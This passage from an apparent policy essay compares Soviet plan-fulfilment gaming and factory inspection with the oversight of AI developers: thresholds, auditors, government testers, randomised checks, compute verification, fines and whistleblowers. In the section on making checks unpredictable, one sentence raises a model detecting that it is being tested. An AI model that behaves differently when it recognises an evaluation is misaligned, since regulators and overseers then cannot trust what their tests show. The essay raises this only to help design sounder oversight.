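A schedule would be more useful for testing standards, where a careful developer has more reason to fear a ratchet. A regulator could promise to leave its definition of an adequate test unchanged for two years, then revise it based on what the whole industry had learned. The most careful developer's work would still help raise the standard, but only when the regulator revised it.

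Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers have ways to update thresholds and, if necessary, replace the measures behind them. A regulator can do this and still keep a promise if it announces beforehand when it will review the rule and what evidence it will use. A promise never to change the number would be easier to believe, but the number would soon be out of date.

No major AI law appears to include a timetable for raising or lowering its thresholds. European law requires the Commission to keep the compute threshold up to date, without specifying when. The EU announced dates for its rules on high-risk systems but postponed them because the technical standards were not ready. Planners made the same mistake when they set a factory's target without securing its materials.

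### Moving managers between jobs

A planner can also weaken the ratchet effect by moving the manager to another job before the higher target takes effect. Ickes and Samuelson (1987), in *Job Transfers and Incentives in Complex Organizations*, observe that Soviet enterprises and the American armed forces both regularly moved people between jobs, even though this wasted skills specific to the old job. They show that transfers can still be worthwhile if they stop people from hiding how productive their jobs are.

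In the earlier ratchet example, the manager kept 10 rubles of a 60-ruble bonus for an extra tonne, a share of 0.17. Suppose the manager has a 30 per cent chance of moving each year. Next year's losses matter to the manager only if he or she is still there, so a ruble next year is worth 0.7/1.1, or 0.64 rubles today. This is equivalent to raising the discount rate from 10 to 57 per cent. In Weitzman's ratchet formula, the share the manager keeps rises to 0.57/(0.57 + 0.5), or 0.53, which makes the extra tonne worth 32 rubles to the manager.

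The drawback is that the manager also cares less about everything else that happens next year. Suppose a repair would reduce this year's bonus by 100 rubles and increase next year's by 150. That increase is worth 136 rubles today to a manager who is sure to stay, but only 95 to one who may leave, so the second manager lets the machine wear out.

Wei (2020) tested job rotation in a laboratory in *Can job rotation eliminate the Ratchet effect*. Telling workers that they would change jobs reduced the ratchet effect. Giving the employer the option of moving workers at a cost also reduced it, although theory had predicted it would not.

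There is no obvious way to apply rotation to AI developers. Rotation works when the overseer learns about the job and the worker can move to a different one. An AI test reveals something about a model, but the company that owns the model stays under the same regulator.

### What competition changed in the laboratory

Charness and colleagues tested whether people would still hide their ability if they could deal with someone else. They recruited 159 students in France to play either firms that owned a campus food stand or talented workers who rented it. A computer played the less talented workers, who made up two thirds of the workforce. Firms could see a worker's output but not the worker's talent.

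Each round began with a week at a low rent. The firm then set the rent for the next two weeks. Talented workers could expect a high rent if they had produced a lot in the first week, but they might pass for less talented workers and pay a low rent if they had produced little.

| Talented worker's first choice | Earnings in week 1 | Likely rent for weeks 2 and 3 | Earnings in weeks 2 and 3 | Total |
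|---|---|---|---|---|
| High output | 35 | 66 | 34 | 69 |
| Low output | 22.5 | 30 | 70 | 92.5 |

In the basic version, each worker had to stay with the same firm for all three weeks. In the second, two firms made offers to each worker. In the third, each firm could choose between two workers. Participants played 20 rounds and changed partners after each.

| Version | Talented workers choosing high output in week 1 | Firms charging the high rent after seeing high output |
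|---|---|---|
| No competition | 37.9 per cent | 92.5 per cent |
| Two firms for each worker | 100 per cent | 30.0 per cent |
| Two workers for each firm | 88.4 per cent | 93.8 per cent |

The workers without competition understood that high output paid more in the short run. In practice rounds that ended after one week, they chose it 92.9 per cent of the time.

When two firms competed for each worker, a firm that charged the high rent usually lost the worker, so most firms did not charge it. When two workers competed for each firm, high output still led to a high rent, but workers who hid their talent risked losing the stand. Firms replaced the worker in 37 per cent of cases after low output and in 9 per cent after high output.

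The effect is large, but few participants made the crucial choice. Only 14 participants played talented workers in the version without competition, and four of them always chose high output, apparently because they did not understand the game. In the version with two firms for each worker, nine participants made all 180 choices.

The experiment is consistent with the evidence that carmakers designed cars around the steps in a fuel tax. Carmakers competed for customers, but they all faced the same tax authority and could not seek better terms from another.

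AI developers have a little more choice, because they can delay or avoid releasing a model in a country with strict rules. Governments that want to attract them may impose lighter duties. This could make developers more open about what their models can do, but only because the information would have fewer consequences. In the experiment, a low rent only left more money with the worker. Regulators who imposed light duties on a dangerous model would get more honesty by giving up much of the public protection they wanted it for.

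Competition between developers is more promising. A government that buys AI services could favour companies whose reports of dangerous abilities are confirmed when outsiders test the models. A company that hid such an ability would risk losing the contract, just as the worker who hid talent lost the food stand. Ordinary customers are unlikely to reward honest reporting.

### Protecting developers that find a danger

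A regulator could also reduce what a developer loses by reporting a dangerous ability. Suppose a thorough test has a 20 per cent chance of finding one. If it does, the developer must spend $20 million on safeguards and loses $30 million in sales from the delayed release. Testing therefore costs the developer an expected $10 million, plus the price of the test itself.

Suppose the developer does not look, and an outsider has a 30 per cent chance of finding the ability if it exists. If the outsider finds it, the developer would pay the same $50 million plus a $40 million fine. The expected cost is 0.2 × 0.3 × $90 million, or $5.4 million, so the developer is better off not looking.

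Suppose a developer that reports the ability promptly is allowed to keep selling the model with the dangerous uses blocked. It avoids the $30 million loss, so the expected cost of looking falls to $4 million, and looking becomes the cheaper choice. Raising the fine above about $117 million would also make looking cheaper than not looking, but a developer might doubt that a regulator would impose such a fine.

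The protection could cover fines and unnecessary delay, but the developer would still have to apply the safeguards. A planner who promised to ignore a factory's spare capacity would lose some output, but a regulator that ignored a model's ability to help make weapons would defeat the purpose of testing. The developer should also face a short deadline for reporting. Otherwise it could keep a bad result secret and claim protection only when outsiders were about to discover it.

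Bommasani and colleagues recommend legal protection, known as a safe harbour, for outsiders who test AI models. This would make discovery more likely, but it would not reduce what a developer loses by reporting its own findings. No major AI law appears to offer developers such protection in return for disclosure.

### Duties that rise gradually

In the earlier compute example, a sharp threshold triggered duties costing $10 million, which gave developers a reason to shrink any model planned at up to 1.6 times the threshold.

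Suppose instead that the cost of the duties starts at zero at the threshold and rises by the same amount with each doubling of compute, reaching $10 million at ten times the threshold. With the same revenue figures, a developer above the threshold would reduce its compute by about 4 per cent. Only developers that had planned to exceed the threshold by less than about 5 per cent would stop exactly at it. A developer that had planned to use 1.6 times the threshold would accept duties costing about $2 million and train a model nearly as large as planned.

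The Soviet government sometimes introduced sharp thresholds even when it was trying to improve incentives. Kushnirsky describes a provision for 1981–85 that let industries keep 50 per cent of any profit above the plan, but only 25 per cent if they beat the plan by more than 3 per cent. Suppose a ministry had a planned profit of 1,000 million rubles and the lower rate applied to the whole excess. It would keep 15 million rubles if it beat the plan by 30 million, but only 10 million if it beat the plan by 40 million.

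Many AI duties are hard to impose in part. A company either reports a serious incident or does not, for example. But regulators could phase in the duties as compute increases, requiring documentation at a low level and adding outside testing and stronger security at higher levels. This would create more thresholds to argue about, though fewer duties would depend on each one.

Existing laws phase in duties only partly. The European and Californian rules both have a lighter and a heavier set, but each set still begins abruptly.

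### Looking at the company or its rivals

A rule that covers all large AI developers gives them less reason to hide what a particular model can do, because a low test score would not exempt them from the basic duties. California and New York both combine a $500 million revenue threshold with a compute threshold, so their laws do not cover a high-revenue company whose models all stay below the compute threshold.

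It is harder for a company to lower its revenue without losing money than to lower its compute estimate. A company with revenue just above $500 million might still delay some sales to get under the threshold, as French firms stay at 49 employees, but a fast-growing developer will probably not stay near the threshold for long. The bigger weakness is that small companies can also build dangerous models, especially as the cost of reaching a given capability falls. A revenue threshold also gives companies a reason to put a risky model in a small subsidiary, unless the rule counts the whole group's revenue.

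Regulators could instead cover models close to the most advanced ones. A leading developer could not escape coverage by holding back a little, because its model would still be close to the most advanced. If it revealed a major advance, the standard would rise for everyone, and some of its rivals might drop out of the covered group. Developers near the edge of the group would have the most reason to understate how advanced their models are.

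European law partly adopts this idea by defining high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, although in practice the fixed compute threshold mostly determines which models are covered. A relative definition suits duties to look for new abilities, which are likely to appear first in the best models. It is less suitable for safeguards against known dangers, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer when other models improve.

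## Independent inspection, audit and penalties as limits on gaming

Rules that reward honesty work only if someone has a fair chance of discovering a false report. Soviet industry relied on two kinds of inspector for this. Factories' own quality departments did little to stop poor work. The army also stationed engineers in the plants that supplied it, and generally got better goods than civilian customers did.

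### Inspectors on the factory's payroll

A factory's quality department was supposed to test its products and reject those below standard. In the civilian engineering industry, the department answered to the director, who could overrule it. *Voenpriemka* (Harrison and Simonov, 2000) reports that in the defence industry the department formally answered to the ministry until at least 1938. But the factory paid the inspectors from its own wage and bonus funds, and the ministry wanted the plan met as much as the director did. Civilian inspectors commonly relaxed their standards toward the end of the month, just before the factory reported its results.

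In February 1938 Mikhail Kaganovich, the minister for the defence industry, proposed putting its quality departments under the factory directors. He argued that while the ministry shared responsibility for defects, directors could too easily blame it for them. The head of the army's engineering administration objected that the engineering industry already worked this way and its quality control was just as bad. Another officer blamed the low status of the inspectors, who typically earned less and had fewer qualifications than the workers they checked.

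Harrison and Simonov doubt that either arrangement would have changed much, because both left inspection to the supplier. Whether the inspector worked for the seller or the buyer mattered more.

### The army's own inspectors

In 1926 the army planned to post 16 to 18 officers to defence factories as "military assistants", who could gather information and give advice but could not refuse a delivery. A statute of February 1930 replaced this scheme with military representatives. According to Harrison and Markevich, the representatives could enter any part of a factory at any hour, read its technical and production records, reject substandard goods and, if necessary, stop production. Managers could appeal to higher authority but could not interfere with the representatives' work.

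The number of army inspectors, including their civilian staff, grew from two or three thousand in 1938 to 20,281 in 1940. Harrison and Simonov guess that a typical plant had 30 to 50 of them. They earned more than the plant's own inspectors. At a meeting in 1947, one official said that quality staff at his factory earned an average of 400 rubles a month, while the army's civilian employees there earned 600 and its officers up to 2,000.

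Harrison and Markevich give several examples of how strict the army inspectors could be:

| Factory | Decision by the army's inspectors |
|---|---|
| Tula gun factory, January and February 1934 | Accepted 800 rifles and no machine guns, from an output of 3,000 carbines and 106 machine guns |
| Defence factory no. 205, March 1938 | Rejected the whole month's output because of badly fitted electric plugs |
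| Munitions factory no. 184, first nine months of 1940 | Scrapped 10.5 per cent of shell cases after the factory's own inspectors had scrapped 2.7 per cent |
| Armament factories nos. 74 and 286, 1946–47 | Rejected more than 40 per cent of output at times |

High rejection rates might only mean that the factories were very bad. The shell cases are better evidence of good inspection because both groups of inspectors examined the same goods. The army's inspectors rejected nearly four times as many as the factory's inspectors, who had gone first and presumably removed the most obvious failures. Some of the army's rejections may have been excessive. Party investigators accused the inspectors at one aircraft factory of being too cautious, although they had found up to 80 defects in aircraft that the factory had passed.

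The system was also expensive. Stansfield Turner, a director of the CIA, called the Soviet approach "brute force" because it combined high production with high rejection rates.

### How factories won over the army's inspectors

Factories soon tried to buy the inspectors' goodwill. In the early 1930s they set up bonus funds for inspectors, usually basing the bonus on the quantity of goods they accepted. A 1934 statute banned such rewards. Some factories then offered apartments, furniture and cars, or sent the defence ministry glowing testimonials about its own inspectors. In April 1938 the defence minister, Kliment Voroshilov, banned these favours too.

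The bans and the good pay seem to have helped, since the archives contain little evidence of bribery. Emigrants interviewed after the war described inspectors who had covered up defective tank turrets and submarine parts. All of these inspectors had gone to prison, so their cases do not show how many others escaped punishment.

Inspectors had less success with costs than with quality. They could test a gun themselves, but only the factory's accounts showed what it had cost to make, and factories often withheld these on grounds of secrecy. In 1935 the army paid 123,900 rubles a tonne for a chemical that cost no more than 70,000 to produce, a markup of at least 77 per cent when the rules allowed 3 per cent. Outside testers of AI face the same difficulty, because they can test a finished model but need the developer's records to find out how much compute went into it.

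### Honest inspectors who signed false reports

Even incorruptible inspectors helped factories falsify their delivery figures. In 1944 an inspector and a factory director signed a telegram reporting that the factory had fulfilled 101.5 per cent of its April plan, although both knew the figure included part of May's output. Party investigators uncovered many such cases in the defence industry, but army inspectors had reported only two of them.

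Harrison and Markevich (2008) point out in *Contracting for Quality under a Dictator* that the inspectors often did this with their superiors' knowledge and approval. They overlooked shortfalls in quantity in exchange for cooperation on quality, as in the earlier gun example. The army gained from this bargain, but the planners in Moscow received false figures. Independent inspectors protect what their employer values, which may not include the accuracy of every reported number.

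Inspectors also became more lenient when the army badly needed the goods. In August 1943 only 4.5 per cent of the T-34 tanks that factory no. 174 presented for inspection were free of defects, and more than half had at least three. Yet in July inspectors across the industry had accepted 99 per cent of the tanks supplied, in many cases after repairs and another test. The party's control commission wanted inspectors to settle most questions about departures from the standard themselves to avoid delaying supplies to the front. This put them under pressure to accept some defects, which may well have been right in wartime.

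The army's control of clothing and footwear was weaker than its control of weapons. A 1937 audit found that at some factories up to half the footwear inspectors had accepted was substandard. Each inspector had to cover at least four to six factories, whereas a weapons plant might have dozens of inspectors. The army probably also cared less about boots than about aircraft, so the number of inspectors may not explain the whole difference.

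In the 1980s Mikhail Gorbachev introduced a version of military inspection in civilian industry, with little effect. Harrison and Simonov argue that military inspection had depended on giving a few defence factories the best staff and materials, which the government could not do for every factory. This is a reason for AI regulators to concentrate their most demanding inspections on a few developers.

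### Auditors that AI companies hire themselves

Six American companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, have promised to add inspectors both inside and outside the company. In September they signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

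On 3 December the companies and the government set dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Date | What each company promised to have by then |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Its own safety-monitoring team, a contract with an outside auditor, and a published timetable for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Basic internal standards for the controls and, if possible, a compliance review by independent board members |

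The internal team resembles a factory quality department, since its members will work for the company they are checking. The external auditor should be more independent, but each company will hire its own and presumably pay for it. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report that quotes the White House statement, mentions no role for the government in choosing or approving auditors. Stan notes that no date is set for the auditors to finish their work. A company can therefore meet its deadline by signing a contract, a month before it must have any standards for the auditor to check.

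Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. These gaps could let an auditor assess controls it had helped to design, or agree to a scope that left out the main risks. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from rules favouring established auditors, but this does not invalidate her objection.

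A company that can choose its auditor can look for a lenient one. Suppose a developer's controls are poor, and each auditing firm has a 30 per cent chance of approving them. If the developer consults five firms that judge independently, the chance that at least one would approve is 83 per cent, even if every auditor is honest. Concern for their reputations would discourage auditors from approving very bad controls, but a firm with only six possible clients may hesitate to offend one of them.

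An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing who chooses and pays the auditor can make a large difference. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied audits of industrial pollution. Plants normally hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Auditors then became much less likely to report a polluting plant as compliant, and the plants reduced their emissions.

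The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't separate the effect of payment from that of the repeated measurements. Air pollution is also easier to measure again than the safety of an AI model. But the companies could adopt a similar arrangement by paying into a common fund and letting the government or another independent body assign the auditors.

The inspection of Soviet shell cases suggests a way to test whether the new auditors are effective. Each auditor could examine controls that the company's internal team had already approved, and publish how many serious faults the team had missed. If auditors regularly found none, either the internal teams would be excellent or the auditors would be adding little. An independent tester could recheck a sample to determine which.

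### Government testers and the AI Office

The American government also offers to test models before their release. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev 2026) describes a framework that the White House discussed with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in August. Companies may submit advanced models up to 30 days before release, and the government promises to keep information confidential and protect intellectual property. The company does not pay these testers, but it can decline to submit its model. In that respect, the testers are more like the military assistants of 1926 than the inspectors who could reject a factory's output.

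The European AI Office has more of the Soviet army inspectors' powers, including the power to have a model withdrawn from the market. Its staff work for the European Commission. But it has to request access to models, and its 36-person evaluation unit was no bigger than the team the army might have kept at one factory.

| Inspector | Who pays | Power to stop a product | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
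| Factory quality department | The factory | Yes, but managers often overruled it | Daily |
| Army inspectors | The defence ministry | Yes | At any hour |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Presumably the company | None announced | For the company and auditor to agree |
| US government testers | The government | None under the voluntary framework | When a company submits a model |
| European AI Office | The European Commission | Yes, through formal proceedings | On request |

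The AI Office's small staff is less of a handicap than this comparison implies. Each gun or pair of boots can have its own defects, so an army inspector had to examine thousands of them. Copies of an AI model are identical, so one thorough test can cover millions of users. This advantage is smaller if the developer updates the model every few weeks or gives different customers different safeguards.

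A government may also need the product too much to reject it. Armed forces and other public bodies increasingly want to use the best AI models, although regulators have no quota of models to fill. If a government came to depend on one company's model, the government's testers might face the same pressure to approve it as the inspectors of wartime tanks did. A warning sign would be a government agency approving a model despite its own testers' objections, on the grounds that a rival country was about to release a better one.

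### Making checks harder to predict

Inspectors who always check the same things at the same time mostly learn how well people prepare for inspections. Bevan and Hood, who studied targets in England's health service, argued that the government had made its measurements too predictable. Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations when they knew officials would be measuring waiting times in emergency departments. Hospitals would have found it harder to prepare this way if they had been less certain what would be measured and when.

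Suppose an AI regulator oversees ten areas of safety but can inspect only two a year. If it announces the two in advance, a developer can neglect the other eight without risking a penalty. If it picks two at random after the developer has finished its work, each area has a 20 per cent chance of inspection. A developer that would save $1 million by neglecting one area would be better off doing the work if the penalty was more than $5 million.

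Regulators could do the same with AI tests by keeping the questions private and replacing them regularly. Developers would know which abilities the tests covered but not the questions. Tasks that resemble ordinary work would also make it harder for a model to detect that it was being tested.

If the test is secret, however, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is fair or whether the regulator is being lenient with a favoured company. Companies also need to know what the law requires of them. A regulator could meet both objections by publishing the duties in advance and the questions after they are retired, while keeping only the choice of questions and the inspection date secret.

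In the simulation of firms that learn to game rules, making the threshold vague reduced clustering only slightly. A firm can still argue that it complied with a vague legal duty, but it has to comply all year if it doesn't know when the inspector will come.

### China's automatic pollution monitors

China reduced false reporting of air pollution by taking reporting away from local officials, whose careers depended partly on the figures. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported levels of PM10, airborne particles no more than 10 micrometres across, just before and just after each city switched to automatic monitors installed by the government.

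Reported PM10 rose by 35 per cent immediately after automation, and the increase lasted. A level reported as 100 under the old system would be reported as 135 under the new one, which implies that the old figures had been about 26 per cent too low. Cities switched on different days, so a spell of bad weather could not explain the pattern. The old figures understated pollution more in poorer cities and in more polluted ones. People also searched online more often for face masks and air filters after the switch, so the false figures had probably led some to do without protection.

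Better instruments might account for part of the jump, since careless measurement can produce wrong figures without dishonesty. The improvement was valuable to the public either way. People can still cheat by interfering with an automated monitor or the air around it, but automation meant the central government no longer had to rely on every local official to write down an honest number.

### Checking a compute figure

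Regulators currently rely mainly on developers' own figures for training compute, but other companies often hold records that could help check them. A firm that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, and electricity records can show whether a data centre was busy.

Such records would expose a large lie more easily than a small one. In the earlier example, a company used 10,000 chips for 28 days, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. If the chips had run at full speed throughout, they would have performed 2.4 × 10^25 operations. Chips never reach that speed in practice, so a regulator might assume that they averaged between 30 and 50 per cent of it, which would put the true figure between 7.3 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A claim of 2 × 10^24 would clearly be suspicious, but the regulator could not tell from the records whether the company had crossed the European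 threshold of 10^25.

Chips could in principle keep a secure record of how much computation they had performed, which would narrow this range. A regulator would still have to find out what the computation was for, since the European rules count fine-tuning but exclude safety tests and most failed experiments. Pollution is easier to monitor because a particle counts toward the total wherever it came from. Simpler counting rules would make verification easier, even if they made the measure slightly less accurate.

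Developers that own their data centres have no landlord whose records a regulator could consult. They may also object that detailed records would reveal trade secrets. An independent verifier could examine the developer's records in private and tell the regulator only whether they were consistent with the reported figure. The verifier would need protection from the pressures that auditors face, particularly if the developer paid for the work.

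### Rare and severe punishment

The Soviet authorities mostly tolerated false reporting by managers but occasionally punished it harshly. In the campaign that began in 1946, courts convicted 242 of the 249 people prosecuted between October and the following January. Harrison found that most offenders went to prison and four received death sentences. The courts punished conspiracy as well as fraud. By his estimate, each additional defendant in a case added three to five months to the average sentence and about a year to the longest.

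But few people faced such a trial. Even during the campaign, courts in Russia, by far the largest Soviet republic, heard no more than about 40 cases of false reporting a month. In normal times the Communist Party dealt with offenders itself. Of the cases its control commission considered proven, four in five ended with a move to another job or a milder penalty, and only one in seven led anyone to consider prosecution. Harrison found no relationship between the size of a fraud and the party's punishment for it, so managers had little reason to expect a harsher penalty for a larger fraud.

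Harrison cites research on crime by the economist Jeffrey Grogger, who found that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity. Nobody has measured this among Soviet managers, whose undetected frauds left no record, but it is plausible in their case. A manager who saw colleagues cheat for years without consequences could easily conclude that the authorities did not mind.

Authorities can also be less likely to impose a penalty when it is severe. Experienced managers were scarce, and the mass arrests of the 1930s had shown Stalin the harm of losing them. AI regulators could be similarly reluctant to impose a fine large enough to damage an important company. Suppose a developer has annual turnover of €20 billion, which makes the European maximum fine of 3 per cent €600 million. If the chance of discovery is 1 per cent, the expected fine is €6 million. If inspections raised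 that chance to 20 per cent, a fine of €30 million would have the same expected cost, and the regulator would find it much easier to impose.

Even certain detection may not deter a violation if the penalty is too small. California's law allows a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. A developer that saved $10 million through one violation would still come out ahead after paying the fine, unless bad publicity or lost customers cost it more than the remaining $9 million.

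Constant checking may also weaken people's own motivation to be honest. Harrison cites experiments by Günther Schulze and Björn Frank in which monitoring had this effect, although it also deterred dishonesty. A regulator might therefore do better to check a few results thoroughly than to demand proof of every small decision, particularly at companies whose staff already take safety seriously.

### Protecting people who speak up

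Soviet investigators depended on insiders to expose frauds that inspectors had missed or helped to hide. Officials praised whistleblowers in principle but did little to protect them. Harrison cites Nicholas Lampert's finding that retaliation was normal because people usually complained about colleagues and immediate superiors, while the authorities who received the complaints were far away. In June 1947 a law on theft of state property made it a crime not to report other people's offences, but it did not make reporting any safer.

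California's SB 53 offers more protection. It forbids AI developers to retaliate against employees responsible for managing serious safety risks for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or someone in the company with the authority to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

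The people most likely to notice gaming may not have those responsibilities. An engineer who runs training jobs might know that a compute figure is wrong, and an outside contractor might see that a dangerous-capability test ended too early. California's general employment law protects employees who report a breach of the law, which would help the engineer if the false figure was illegal. But a weak test may break no law and pose no obvious danger by itself, so someone who reported it might have no protection under either law.

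SB 53 also offers whistleblowers no reward. The American securities regulator pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in large cases, which can compensate them for a ruined career. The same share of a $1 million fine would be at most $300,000, less than many AI researchers earn in a year. Higher fines would make such rewards more useful, although larger rewards would also attract more weak or malicious complaints.
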